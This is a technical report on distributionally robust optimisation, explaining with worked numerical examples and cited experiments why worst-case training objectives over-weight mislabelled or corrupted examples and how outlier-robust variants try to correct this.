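# Outlier-robust distributionally robust optimisation: why worst-case objectives over-weight outliers and how to correct for it

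## Background: training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for fitting a statistical model when the data it is used on may follow a different distribution from the training data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples. DRO minimises the largest expected loss over a set of distributions near the training data, so that the model still works when the population changes within chosen limits. Machine-learning researchers use it mainly to protect small groups, whose losses have little effect on the average. Its best-known weakness is that it also puts extra weight on mislabelled and corrupted examples, because they too tend to have high losses. Outlier-robust DRO tries to correct this while still protecting small groups.

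### Why a good average is not enough

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given N training examples, ERM picks the model parameters θ with the smallest average loss, where the loss ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the model does on example z. Every example has weight 1/N, so a group that makes up one per cent of the data gets one per cent of the weight, however badly the model does on it.

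A model can have high average accuracy and still fail often on a small group, as *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) shows. Photographs of birds were placed on backgrounds of land or water, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land, and a neural network was trained with ERM to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The network classified 97.3% of test images correctly overall, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, average accuracy was 94.8% and the worst group's accuracy was 41.1%. A model could misclassify every image in a group of 56 out of 4,795 and lose only about 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy.

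Newer work still finds the gap. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), simple classifiers fitted to the features of a small pretrained network reach 97.3% accuracy on landbirds over land but 56.5% on waterbirds over land. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) use the term "representation disparity" for a low average loss alongside a high loss in a small group. Their opening example is speech recognition, where systems with high overall accuracy make systematically more errors on minority accents.

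The damage grows if the small group becomes larger once the model is in use. This is an example of subpopulation shift, in which the proportions of the groups differ between training and use but the groups themselves stay the same. Accuracy on any new mixture is a weighted average of the accuracies on the groups, so it cannot fall below the accuracy on the worst one. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, sometimes in a modified form. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), for instance, takes the lowest accuracy among four groups for each attribute, such as sex, and then averages over the attributes.

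### The worst-case objective

DRO replaces the average with a worst case. In symbols, it solves

min over θ of sup over Q ∈ U of E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)].

Here Z is a random example, Q is a distribution it might come from, E_Q is the expected value under Q, and sup (supremum) is the largest value, or the limit the values approach if there is no largest. U is the uncertainty set, the collection of distributions the user wants protection against. The user chooses the model whose highest expected loss over the distributions in U is lowest. If U contains only the training distribution, the problem is ERM again. In most modern versions, U is a ball containing all distributions within a radius ρ of the training distribution, under some measure of distance.

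The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Early uncertainty sets also fixed only a few such summary statistics. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so these sets always included implausible ones. From about 2013, researchers turned to balls, which are sets of all distributions within a given distance of the observed data. How distance is measured determines what kinds of change the worst case can include.

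### Reweighting examples, moving them, or mixing groups

An f-divergence measures how far one distribution reweights another. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it as

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(dQ/dP)].

The ratio dQ/dP is the weight of an example under Q divided by its weight under the training distribution P. The function f is convex with f(1) = 0, so leaving the weights alone costs nothing. Setting f(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives the χ² divergence, and f(t) = t log t − t + 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose Q doubles the weight of half the data and drops the other half. The χ² divergence is then 0.5 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence about 0.69. (Hashimoto and colleagues leave out the ½, so their χ² radii are twice as large for the same ball.)

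Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a limiting case of the same family. Its f is zero up to 1/α and infinite beyond, where the tail fraction α is between 0 and 1. Reweighting therefore carries no penalty as long as no example's weight grows by more than a factor of 1/α. With N training examples, the weights must add up to one and none may exceed 1/(αN) (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020, *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*).

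Wasserstein balls, unlike f-divergence balls, include distributions with examples that were absent from the training data. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one into the other. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares it to the effort of carrying a pile of sand into a hole of a given shape. In the bird example, an f-divergence ball only allows the existing photographs to be reweighted, whereas a Wasserstein ball allows the photographs themselves to be altered. The paper also shows that, for linear models with a loss of bounded slope and labels held fixed, the Wasserstein worst-case loss equals the average loss plus a penalty, which is the radius of the ball times the size of the coefficients. In that case, protecting against moved examples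 is a familiar kind of regularisation, meaning a penalty that keeps a model simple.

Users who know the groups in their data can choose a much smaller uncertainty set. Group DRO takes the worst case over all mixtures of these groups, which represent the possible subpopulation shifts. A mixture's expected loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so the worst case puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, and training minimises that loss.

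Changing the objective matters only if the model cannot fit all the training data. In the CelebA experiment, the network fitted nearly every training image in every group, so both objectives were already close to their minimum, and Group DRO and ERM reached the same worst-group test accuracy, 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on the network's weights, which prevented a perfect fit. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% under Group DRO but fell to 37.8% under ERM. Average accuracy was somewhat lower under Group DRO, at 93.5% compared with 95.8% under ERM.

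### CVaR on ten losses

CVaR is the simplest of the reweighting objectives, and several of the remedies for outliers build on it. It came to machine learning from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, wanted portfolios with a low risk of large losses and proved a formula that makes the quantity easy to minimise. In the notation used here it reads

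CVaR_α(θ) = inf over η of { η + E_P[(ℓ(θ; Z) − η)₊] / α }.

η is a threshold on the loss. The excess over the threshold, (ℓ − η)₊, is ℓ − η where the loss is above η and zero where it is below. E_P averages the excess over all the training data, dividing by α scales it up, and inf (infimum) means the smallest value that any choice of η can give. That value is the average loss over the worst α share of the data.

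Suppose a model has these losses on ten training examples: 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 2.0 and 3.0. Their average, which ERM would minimise, is 0.7. With α = 0.2, the worst share is the two examples with losses 2.0 and 3.0, so CVaR should be 2.5. The average excess is the total excess divided by 10, so dividing it by 0.2 gives half the total excess.

| Threshold η | Total excess over η | η + total excess / 2 |
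|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Every threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 gives the minimum of 2.5, because each separates the two worst losses from the rest. A lower threshold also counts excess loss from examples outside the tail, and a higher one overstates the loss in the tail.

The tail can contain a fractional number of examples. With α = 0.25, it contains 2.5 of the ten. The cap on each weight is then 1/(0.25 × 10) = 0.4, so the two largest losses get 0.4 each, the next one gets the remaining 0.2, and CVaR is 0.4 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.1. Uryasev gets the same three weights for a tail of 2.5 out of six equally likely losses in the lecture slides *Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR)*.

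The formula also removes the inner maximisation, so one can minimise over θ and η together without searching for a worst distribution at every step. This joint problem is convex whenever the loss is convex in θ.

### Protection without group labels

Group DRO needs to know which group each training example belongs to. Often nobody does. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that operators of speech recognisers or translation systems may not ask users for sensitive demographic information, and that it may be unclear beforehand which groups need protection. CVaR gets round this. Take any group g that makes up a share of at least α of the training distribution, and write E_g for the average within it. For every threshold η,

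E_g[ℓ] ≤ η + E_g[(ℓ − η)₊]

≤ η + E_P[(ℓ − η)₊] / α.

The first line holds because a loss never exceeds the threshold plus its excess over the threshold. The second holds because the group's members contribute at least α × E_g[(ℓ − η)₊] to the population's average excess, and no one else's excess is negative. The bound holds for every η, including the one that gives the minimum, so the group's average loss is at most CVaR_α.

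The CVaR bounds the loss of every sufficiently large group, whether men, women, speakers with a given accent or a group no one has thought to name. The user has to supply only α, a lower bound on the share of the smallest group worth protecting. The χ² ball offers the same kind of guarantee. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that, when α is at most one half, worst-group loss is at most CVaR, which is at most the χ² worst case with radius ½(1/α − 1)². For α = 0.1 that radius is 40.5, but a group with a tenth of the data lies at a χ² divergence of only 4.5, so the ball includes far more than the groups it has to cover.

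The bound can be loose for CVaR as well. In the ten-loss example, the examples with losses 2.0 and 3.0 may have nothing in common, so there may be no real group of two with an average loss as high as 2.5. Hashimoto and colleagues expect the bound to be tight when everyone in a group suffers about the same loss. They describe the bad case as a group that does well on average but has a tail of hard cases about as large as the smallest group. Training then focuses on that tail and may do little for the group that needs help.

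Their own test suggests that the protection can still be worth having. They trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English, and gave the χ² version of DRO no dialect labels. Crowd workers then retyped held-out tweets with the help of each system and rated it. For the minority dialect, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 out of 5 under ERM to 4.0 under DRO, and the share of users retained rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Results for the majority dialect were slightly worse. These figures come from a simulation of user numbers fitted to the workers' answers, so they are weaker evidence than data from a deployed product. Still, the guarantee for unnamed groups is the main reason to accept worse average performance, and remedies for outliers are designed to preserve it.

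### High losses with another cause

In this report, an outlier is a training example that does not come from the clean distribution on which the model should do well. Examples include a mislabelled photograph and a reading from a broken sensor. A correctly labelled photograph of a rare bird is not an outlier, even if the model's loss on it is just as high.

A small estimation problem from Hashimoto and colleagues shows the difficulty. The task is to choose one number θ for data in two groups, where the loss is the distance from θ to each data point. Nine tenths of the data lie around −1 and one tenth around +1. ERM returns about −1.0, which fits only the majority. DRO returns a value close to 0, about equally far from both groups. This is the fair compromise if the tenth at +1 are people with different needs.

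Now suppose that the tenth at +1 are typing errors, in which someone left out a minus sign. The losses are the same, so DRO still returns a value close to 0, but the right answer is now −1, which ERM returned. DRO makes this mistake because the worst-case objective depends only on the losses, not on their causes. Hashimoto and colleagues noted this conflict in 2018, writing that high-loss examples planted by an adversary "can easily resemble a minority group". They left open whether any algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers.

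## How worst-case weights concentrate on outliers

The weight the worst case puts on outliers depends on the shape and size of the uncertainty set. For f-divergence balls, simple algebra gives this weight exactly. For Wasserstein balls, the problem comes instead from the distance between the outliers and the rest of the data.

### From losses to weights

Write w for an example's weight under the worst distribution divided by its weight under the training distribution P. ERM has w = 1 everywhere. The worst case over an f-divergence ball solves

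maximise E_P[wℓ] subject to w ≥ 0, E_P[w] = 1 and E_P[f(w)] ≤ ρ.

The standard method puts a price on each constraint: η per unit of weight and λ per unit of divergence. The problem then splits into a small one for each example, which is to choose the w that maximises w(ℓ − η) − λf(w). Where f is smooth and the best w is positive, it satisfies f′(w) = (ℓ − η)/λ. Since f is convex, its slope f′ never falls as w grows, so an example with a higher loss never gets less weight than one with a lower loss. The usual choices of f differ in how steeply the weight climbs:

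- CVaR: w = 1/α for losses above η and w = 0 for losses below it. Examples exactly at η share whatever weight is left.
- χ² divergence: w = (ℓ − t)₊/λ, where t = η − λ. The weight is zero up to the threshold t and then rises in a straight line.
- Kullback–Leibler divergence: w = exp((ℓ − η)/λ), so the weight is exponential in the loss.

Blanchet and colleagues show that the gradient of the worst-case loss is the sum of the examples' own gradients, each multiplied by its worst-case weight. An example with w = 20 therefore contributes twenty times as much to the gradient as it does under ERM. With squared error, an example with a large error r already has a gradient proportional to r, and its χ² weight grows with its loss, r². Its contribution therefore grows roughly as r³ if the threshold and λ stay fixed.

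### Twenty bad labels in a thousand

In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 examples, 880 majority examples have a loss of 0.2, 100 minority examples have a loss of 1, and 20 mislabelled examples have a loss of 5. The user wants to protect any group that makes up at least a tenth of the data, so α = 0.1.

CVaR gives weight to the examples with the highest losses first. Each example can have at most ten times its original weight, so the worst-case distribution puts 1% on each of 100 examples, made up of the 20 outliers and 80 minority examples. The outliers get 20% of the weight, and the CVaR is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8.

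For χ², the smallest radius that includes every group making up a tenth of the data gives the constraint ½E[(w − 1)²] ≤ 4.5. The losses have a mean of 0.376 and a standard deviation of 0.703. As long as no weight reaches zero, the straight-line rule becomes w = 1 + k(ℓ − 0.376), and the radius fixes k at 3/0.703, or about 4.27. The resulting weights are 0.25 for the majority, 3.66 for the minority and 20.7 for the outliers, all positive as the rule requires.

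With the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ = 1, the weights are proportional to exp(loss). An outlier with a loss of 5 then has about 120 times (e⁵/e^0.2) the weight of a majority example with a loss of 0.2.

| Objective | Majority's share of weight | Minority's share | Outliers' share | Weighted average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88% | 10% | 2% | 0.38 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 1.80 |
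| χ², radius 4.5 | 22% | 37% | 41% | 2.48 |
| Weights proportional to exp(loss) | 25% | 6% | 69% | 3.55 |

All three worst-case objectives give the outliers more weight than ERM does, but not all of them do the same for the minority. Exponential weights are meant to protect the minority, yet they reduce its share of the weight from 10% under ERM to 6%. CVaR does much better, giving the minority four times as much weight as the outliers, close to the five-to-one ratio in the data, and taking the extra weight from the majority. Under χ², the outliers get more weight than the minority.

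If the outliers' loss rises from 5 to 50 and nothing else changes, their share of the weight under CVaR is still 20%, because CVaR gives every example in the tail the same weight however high its loss. Under χ² the outliers' share rises slightly, to 44%, but the minority's share drops from 37% to about 9%, again below its share under ERM. With weights proportional to exp(loss), the outliers get nearly 100% of the weight.

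This last result depends on keeping λ fixed. If the user fixes the radius instead, λ has to grow with the losses to keep the weights inside the ball. A group with a tenth of the data lies at a Kullback–Leibler divergence of log 10, or about 2.30. In a ball of that radius, the outliers get 73% of the weight at a loss of 5 and never more than 74%, however high their loss. Some algorithms use a fixed constant. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses an update that multiplies each example's gradient by the exponential of its adjusted loss divided by a constant. The adjustment subtracts a score for suspected outliers, because the exponential would otherwise give them large weights.

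### Variance, spread and the bad end of the losses

The χ² result has another reading. Blanchet and colleagues show that for a small radius and a smooth f, the worst-case loss is approximately

average loss + √(2ρ × variance of the losses / f″(1)).

For χ², f″(1) = 1, and the formula is exact as long as no weight reaches zero. In the example it gives 0.376 + 3 × 0.703 = 2.48. Minimising this objective favours losses that are both low and similar, which is a reasonable way to treat groups more equally. But variance is very sensitive to extreme values. The 20 outliers contribute 87% of the variance when each has a loss of 5 and 98% when each has a loss of 50, so most of the possible reduction in variance comes from fitting the wrong labels.

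*Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) studies how fast the worst-case cost rises when an uncertainty set first grows beyond the training distribution. For smooth f-divergences, this rate measures the spread of all the losses. For an objective that mixes the average loss with a little CVaR, the rate is CVaR minus the average loss, which depends on the spread in the upper tail. In the example, this difference is 1.42 when the outliers' loss is 5 and 9.52 when it is 50. If the tail shrinks to a single training example, the rate becomes the largest loss minus the average, so one corrupted example can determine it.

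CVaR therefore still depends on how extreme the outliers are, even though their share of the weight is fixed. Its value rises from 1.8 to 10.8 when their loss goes from 5 to 50. The minority's loss of 1 is below both values, so CVaR's guarantee still holds, but we learn almost nothing about that loss from a bound of 10.8.

### Why rarer groups make it worse

The 20% share follows from a general rule. Suppose a share ε of the training data are outliers, and their losses are the highest of all. CVaR gives each of them the maximum weight of 1/α until the tail is full, so together they hold

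min(1, ε/α)

of the weight. No arrangement of losses can give them more, because no example can exceed the cap.

With 2% outliers, their share of the weight is 4% at α = 0.5, 10% at α = 0.2, 20% at α = 0.1 and 40% at α = 0.05. At α = 0.02, the outliers fill the whole tail. The minority of 100 then has no weight, although it is five times as large as the smallest group the user asked to protect. Lowering α to protect a rarer group therefore raises the outliers' share in inverse proportion to α, unless the fraction of outliers also falls.

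The smallest group in a real dataset can be close in size to the set of noisy examples. Zhai and colleagues report that the smallest of their groups in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, and they conjecture that about 0.5% of the examples are noise. If a user set α to that group's share of the data and the noisy examples had the highest losses, roughly 60% of the weight could go to noise.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, point out that this directly conflicts with robust statistics, the field that studies estimation from contaminated data. A simple robust estimator might discard the share ε of examples with the highest losses. CVaR with a tail of 1 − ε instead discards the share ε with the lowest losses, and the paper calls it "the opposite of robust estimation" in this sense.

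Training in small batches also makes the outliers' share of the weight unstable. Neural networks usually learn from a small random batch of examples at each step, and Zhai and colleagues compute the worst case within each batch. In a batch of 100 with α = 0.1, each of the ten examples in the tail has a tenth of the weight. If 2% of the data are outliers, the average batch contains two, but about 13% of batches contain none and about 14% contain four or more. The outliers' share of the weight can therefore jump between zero and 40% from one step to the next. This may partly explain why DRO's accuracy on real data often swings during training.

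### How little a χ² ball needs

A χ² ball has no cap on single weights, only a budget for all of them together. To find the largest share q that outliers can take, raise all their weights equally, to q/ε, and lower all the others equally, to (1 − q)/(1 − ε). The divergence is then (q − ε)²/(2ε(1 − ε)). Setting it equal to ρ gives

q = ε + √(2ρε(1 − ε)),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With ε = 0.02 and ρ = 4.5, this is 0.02 + 3 × 0.14 = 44%, the value the outliers reached at a loss of 50.

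When the outlier fraction ε is small and the χ² radius is just large enough to include every group of size α, outliers can receive a share of the weight close to √(ε/α), compared with ε/α under CVaR. The relative difference is large when outliers are very rare. With α = 0.1, a single extreme example among 1,000 can receive 1% of the weight under CVaR, but 9.6% under χ² with a radius of 4.5.

Zhai and colleagues use a still larger radius, ½(1/α − 1)², which is 40.5 for α = 0.1. In the example, putting all the weight on the 20 outliers gives each of them w = 50 and every other example w = 0. The divergence is ½(0.02 × 49² + 0.98 × 1) = 24.5, well inside the ball. The worst-case distribution therefore consists entirely of mislabelled examples, with a loss of 5, and the other 980 examples have no influence on the next training step.

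Fewer than 20 outliers can take all the weight. At this radius, that can happen once their share ε of the data satisfies 1/ε − 1 ≤ (1/α − 1)². For α = 0.1, 13 outliers in 1,000 are enough. For small α, the required share is close to α², so if a user sets α = 0.01 to protect groups that make up 1% of the data, about one corrupted example in 10,000 could take all the weight. In their CelebA experiments, Zhai and colleagues got the best results at α = 0.3 for χ² and α = 0.1 for CVaR. They attribute the difference to χ² being less stable. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.3 shrinks the χ² radius from 40.5 to about 2.7.

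### Wasserstein balls and distant points

Wasserstein DRO moves examples instead of reweighting them. In the linear case, it only adds a penalty to the average loss, so every training example still has weight 1/N. Outliers instead cause problems through the size of the ball that the user needs.

The protection holds only if the ball, centred on the training data, contains the distribution on which the model will be used. Suppose the clean data lie close together, and 20 of 1,000 training points are outliers 50 units away. Turning the training distribution into the clean one requires moving 2% of the mass 50 units, so the Wasserstein distance between them is about 0.02 × 50 = 1. To protect against real changes of up to 0.1, the radius then has to be about 1.1.

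A larger ball contains much more than the clean distribution. A radius of 1.1 also allows every example to move by 1.1 units, or a tenth of them to move by 11. Wang and colleagues note that the large radius admits many unlikely distributions and makes the model too conservative. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) shows that when the ball contains the clean distribution, the excess risk is at most twice the radius times the steepest slope of the best model's loss. Raising the radius from 0.1 to 1.1 makes this bound eleven times larger.

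The Wasserstein-2 distance, which averages squared distances and then takes the square root, is even more sensitive to a few remote points. Malik, Kargin and Hassibi (2026), in *Distributionally Robust K-Means Clustering*, use it for a method that groups data around a chosen number of centres. They prove that, with high probability, the ball contains the clean distribution if its radius is

r₁ + √ε × (D + r₁ + r₂).

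D is the Wasserstein-2 distance between the clean distribution and the outliers' distribution. The terms r₁ and r₂ allow for sampling error in the two sets of points and shrink as the sets grow. With 2% outliers and D = 50, the outliers add about 7 to the radius, whereas they would add 1 with the ordinary Wasserstein distance. Because of the square root, removing three quarters of the outliers only halves the amount they add.

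A large ball does not harm every task. Malik and colleagues tested how well their method detects corrupted images by flagging the points farthest from any cluster centre. In a sample of 500 handwritten digits with 2.5% corrupted, it found every outlier in every run, while ordinary k-means found 46% on average. However, they tuned the strength of the protection by hand instead of using the formula for the radius, and flagging outliers is easier than fitting an accurate model to data that contains them.

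### Too small or too large a radius

The problem remains even when the ball is small. Nietert and colleagues describe regression problems in which outliers drive the excess risk of standard Wasserstein DRO to infinity. A single-feature version of their construction is simple enough to work through.

The clean data satisfy y = x, where x follows a standard normal distribution. The model predicts y as θx, and its loss is the absolute error, so the best slope is θ = 1. Now move a tenth of the points from (x, x) to (Cx, −C²x) for some large number C. The moved points lie on a line with slope −C. For any θ between −C and 1, the average loss is the mean size of x, about 0.8, times

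0.9(1 − θ) + 0.1C(θ + C).

Lowering θ by one unit raises the first term by 0.9 and reduces the second by 0.1C. If C is more than 9, the reduction is larger, so the average loss is lowest at θ = −C, where the line passes through all the outliers. The Wasserstein penalty does little to prevent this. With a radius of 0.1, it adds at most 0.1 per unit of slope, which raises the critical value of C only to about 10.3. At C = 20, the fitted slope is −20 and the excess risk on clean data is 0.8 × 21, or about 17. The excess risk rises to about 81 at C = 100 and keeps growing with C.

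Suppose the user instead makes the ball large enough to contain the clean distribution. A tenth of the mass has to move a distance of about C² times the size of x, so the radius must be about 0.08C², or 32 at C = 20. The penalty is then so heavy that the fitted slope is almost zero, and the model learns almost nothing from the data. It no longer follows the outliers as it did with the small radius, and the excess risk is about 0.8 rather than unbounded, but this is no better than predicting zero for every input.

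Li and colleagues show that if the loss grows faster than in proportion to the prediction, as squared error does, the worst case over an ordinary Wasserstein ball is infinite at any positive radius, even when the data contain no outliers. Moving a share δ of the data a distance ρ/δ uses up the radius ρ. With squared error, the resulting loss is proportional to δ × (ρ/δ)² = ρ²/δ, which grows without bound as δ shrinks. The worst case in effect creates an outlier by placing a tiny share of the data extremely far away. Losses of bounded slope, such as absolute error, keep the worst case finite, but as the regression example shows, they do not protect against outliers already in the data.

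### When the effect is weak

Worst-case weights concentrate on outliers only when the outliers' losses are much higher than those of the clean examples. Bounding the loss therefore limits the outliers' share of the weight, although it does not remove them from the tail. If no loss in the 1,000-point example could exceed 1, the 20 outliers would have the same loss as the minority of 100. CVaR at α = 0.1 and χ² with a radius of 4.5 would both put all their weight on these 120 examples. If they split it evenly, the outliers would hold 17% and the minority 83%. With weights proportional to exp(loss), the outliers' share would fall from 69% to about 4%.

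Outliers with ordinary losses can lose weight. If the mislabelled examples had a loss of 0.2, like the majority, CVaR and χ² would give all their weight to the minority and none to the outliers, which get 2% of the weight under ERM. A mislabelled example can have a low loss when its wrong label matches what the model would have predicted anyway. It can also have a low loss when a flexible network memorises its training labels, but in that case the model has already learned the error.

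A large α also reduces the weight on outliers. At α = 0.5, CVaR gives the 20 outliers with a loss of 5 only 4% of the weight, though χ² still gives them 15% with the smallest radius that includes every group making up half the population. However, the guarantee then no longer covers groups smaller than half the population.

Group labels can also reduce the influence of outliers, because Group DRO weights whole groups rather than single examples. If the 20 outliers carry the majority's group label, the majority's average loss is only 0.31, so all the weight goes to the minority, whose loss is 1, and the outliers get none. But if each outlier has a loss of 50, the majority's average rises to 1.31, which is higher than the minority's. Group DRO then trains only on the majority, so the minority loses all its protection because of 20 bad labels.

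## What happens when outliers are removed or added

In theory, outliers can receive most of the weight in a worst-case distribution, but DRO could perform poorly on real data for other reasons. The most direct tests remove suspicious examples from a training set, or add wrong labels to it, and compare the effects on DRO and ERM.

### Early disappointments in classification

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, compared DRO with ERM on eight classification datasets, using linear models and a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.5. DRO had a higher average test error on all eight, though the gap on one was only 0.1 percentage points. Robustness might require accepting a higher average error, so they also computed the error under the worst change in class proportions. By that measure DRO did worse than ERM on five datasets,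 better on two and the same on one. When they restricted the worst case to reweighting whole classes rather than single examples, the error fell below ERM's on seven of the eight.

Part of their explanation concerns the loss function rather than outliers. Classification usually aims for a low error rate, which means a loss of 1 for each mistake and 0 otherwise. The worst case then raises the weight of all mistakes equally, so the worst-case error rate depends only on how many there are. Under CVaR with α = 0.1, for example, error rates of 4% and 6% become worst-case error rates of 40% and 60%, so the ranking of the two models doesn't change. Hu and colleagues prove that f-divergence balls in general preserve this ranking until the worst-case error reaches 100%.

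Training normally uses a smoother loss, so DRO and ERM can still produce different models. For models with a single numerical output, Hu and colleagues showed that any stationary point of DRO is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. The slope of the steeper loss is the original slope multiplied by a factor that never decreases as the original loss rises. Steeper losses are more sensitive to outliers, and Hu and colleagues suggested that this might explain DRO's poor results. This remained a conjecture because their experiments varied the objective but not the data. Hashimoto and colleagues also left the problem of outliers open.

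The weights also matter little when a network fits almost every training image, as in the CelebA experiment. Sagawa and colleagues attribute the low worst-group accuracy there to poor generalisation on some groups. In the doctoral dissertation *Contextures*, Zhai (2025) explains why the weights stop mattering. In a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared-error loss, every step of gradient descent adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels exactly, so training ends at the same model whatever the weights are, provided they converge to positive values. Zhai proves a similar result for very wide neural networks.

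The error-rate argument or the perfect-fit argument alone would imply that DRO performs about as well as ERM. Neither explains why DRO would perform clearly worse, or why its accuracy would swing during training.

### Deleting cases and flipping labels

Zhai and colleagues found both problems in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They had 5,049 training cases and measured accuracy on four overlapping groups: white, non-white, male and female. They trained a small neural network with ERM, with CVaR and with the χ² version of DRO. Both DRO methods had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM. Their test accuracy also fluctuated during training, while ERM's stayed steady.

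To test whether outliers were responsible, Zhai and colleagues removed likely ones in five rounds, each time training a new model with ERM and deleting the 200 training cases with the highest loss. On the remaining 4,049 cases, both DRO methods trained steadily and did better than ERM. The researchers then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, about 810. ERM's accuracy fell slightly, but DRO's fell a lot and became unstable again.

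On the original data, the training loss followed a smooth curve while test accuracy jumped. If the optimiser were causing the jumps, for example by taking steps that are too large, the training loss should jump too, because the optimiser minimises it. The smooth curve therefore points to a mismatch between a low worst-case loss and accurate predictions, but it does not show that outliers cause the mismatch.

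### Hard cases can cause the same swings

The deleted cases made up a fifth of the training set, and their high loss was the only evidence that they were errors. People with similar records can behave differently, so some of these cases were probably unlikely outcomes that had been recorded correctly. A hypothetical example shows that such cases alone could produce most of the COMPAS pattern.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical features, and 300 of them reoffend. Every record is correct. The model gives all of them the same probability p of reoffending, and its loss is −log p for those who do and −log(1 − p) for those who do not. ERM sets p = 0.3, so the model predicts that nobody will reoffend and is right 70% of the time.

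Under CVaR with α = 0.3, the tail contains 300 people. While p is below 0.5, the reoffenders have the highest losses and fill the whole tail, so training raises p. Above 0.5, the people who did not reoffend fill the tail and training lowers p, so the model hovers around 0.5. The CVaR is 0.71 at both p = 0.49 and p = 0.51, but accuracy is 70% in one case and 30% in the other. Accuracy therefore swings while the training loss looks smooth, even though the data contain no outliers.

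Suppose we now delete the 200 cases with the highest loss under ERM, all of them reoffenders. The tail of the remaining 800 contains 240 people, of whom 100 reoffended, so CVaR is lowest at p = 100/240, or about 0.42. That is far enough from 0.5 for the predictions to be stable. If we then flip 20% of the remaining labels, the number of recorded reoffenders rises to 220, which almost fills the tail, and p returns to 0.5.

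| Stage | Recorded reoffenders | p under ERM | p under CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 300 of 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| After deleting 200 cases | 100 of 800 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| After flipping 20% of labels | 220 of 800 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

ERM predicts the same outcome throughout, and it also barely changed in the COMPAS experiment. The example shows that deleting high-loss cases makes the labels easier to predict for any method, and that this can make DRO more stable whether or not the deleted records were wrong. It does not explain why DRO overtook ERM on the reduced data.

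Zhai acknowledges that the deleted cases may not all be outliers, and offers the label flips as further support. The flipped labels are known errors, so they show that wrong labels are enough to destabilise DRO while hardly affecting ERM, but not that wrong labels caused the instability in the original data. DORO's better results cannot show this either, because DORO ignores the highest-loss examples during training, whether they are hard cases or errors. Checking a sample of the deleted cases against court records would be more informative.

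### Group DRO with wrong labels

More recent experiments add wrong labels to datasets with known groups. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) flipped training labels at random in the waterbird and CelebA datasets and in CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. They kept the validation labels clean and used them to choose the best version of each model. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

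| Dataset | ERM, no flips | Group DRO, no flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.6 | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| CelebA | 47.7 | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| CivilComments | 58.6 | 69.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 | 50.1 |

With 20% of the labels flipped, Group DRO does worse on the waterbird data than ERM does on the clean data, even though Group DRO has a group label for every training example. But there are no ERM results with flipped labels, so these figures do not show that Group DRO is more sensitive to them than ERM.

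The closest comparison in the same study is with AFR (automatic feature reweighting), which trains a network with ERM and then retrains the last layer with extra weight on high-loss examples. On CivilComments with flipped labels, tuning on the clean validation data favoured almost equal weights, so AFR behaved much like ERM with balanced classes. Its worst-group accuracy fell only from 66.2% to 63.3% at 30% noise, while Group DRO's fell by 19 points. This suggests that group weighting causes some of Group DRO's drop in accuracy, though balancing the classes probably helped AFR too.

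Label noise harms Group DRO even though the method weights whole groups and cannot single out a bad example. The sizes of the waterbird groups suggest that this happens because mislabelled images fill the smallest group. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and only 56 waterbirds on land. Flipping 10% of the labels marks about 350 of those landbirds as waterbirds. If the group labels follow the recorded class, these images join the roughly 50 waterbirds on land that still have the right label, and 87% of the smallest group is mislabelled. At 30% noise the figure is 96%. Group DRO then has to keep the loss low both for correctly labelled landbirds on land and for a group made up almost entirely of mislabelled ones. The best compromise is a probability near one half for nearly every bird on land, which would fit the accuracies just above 50% in the table.

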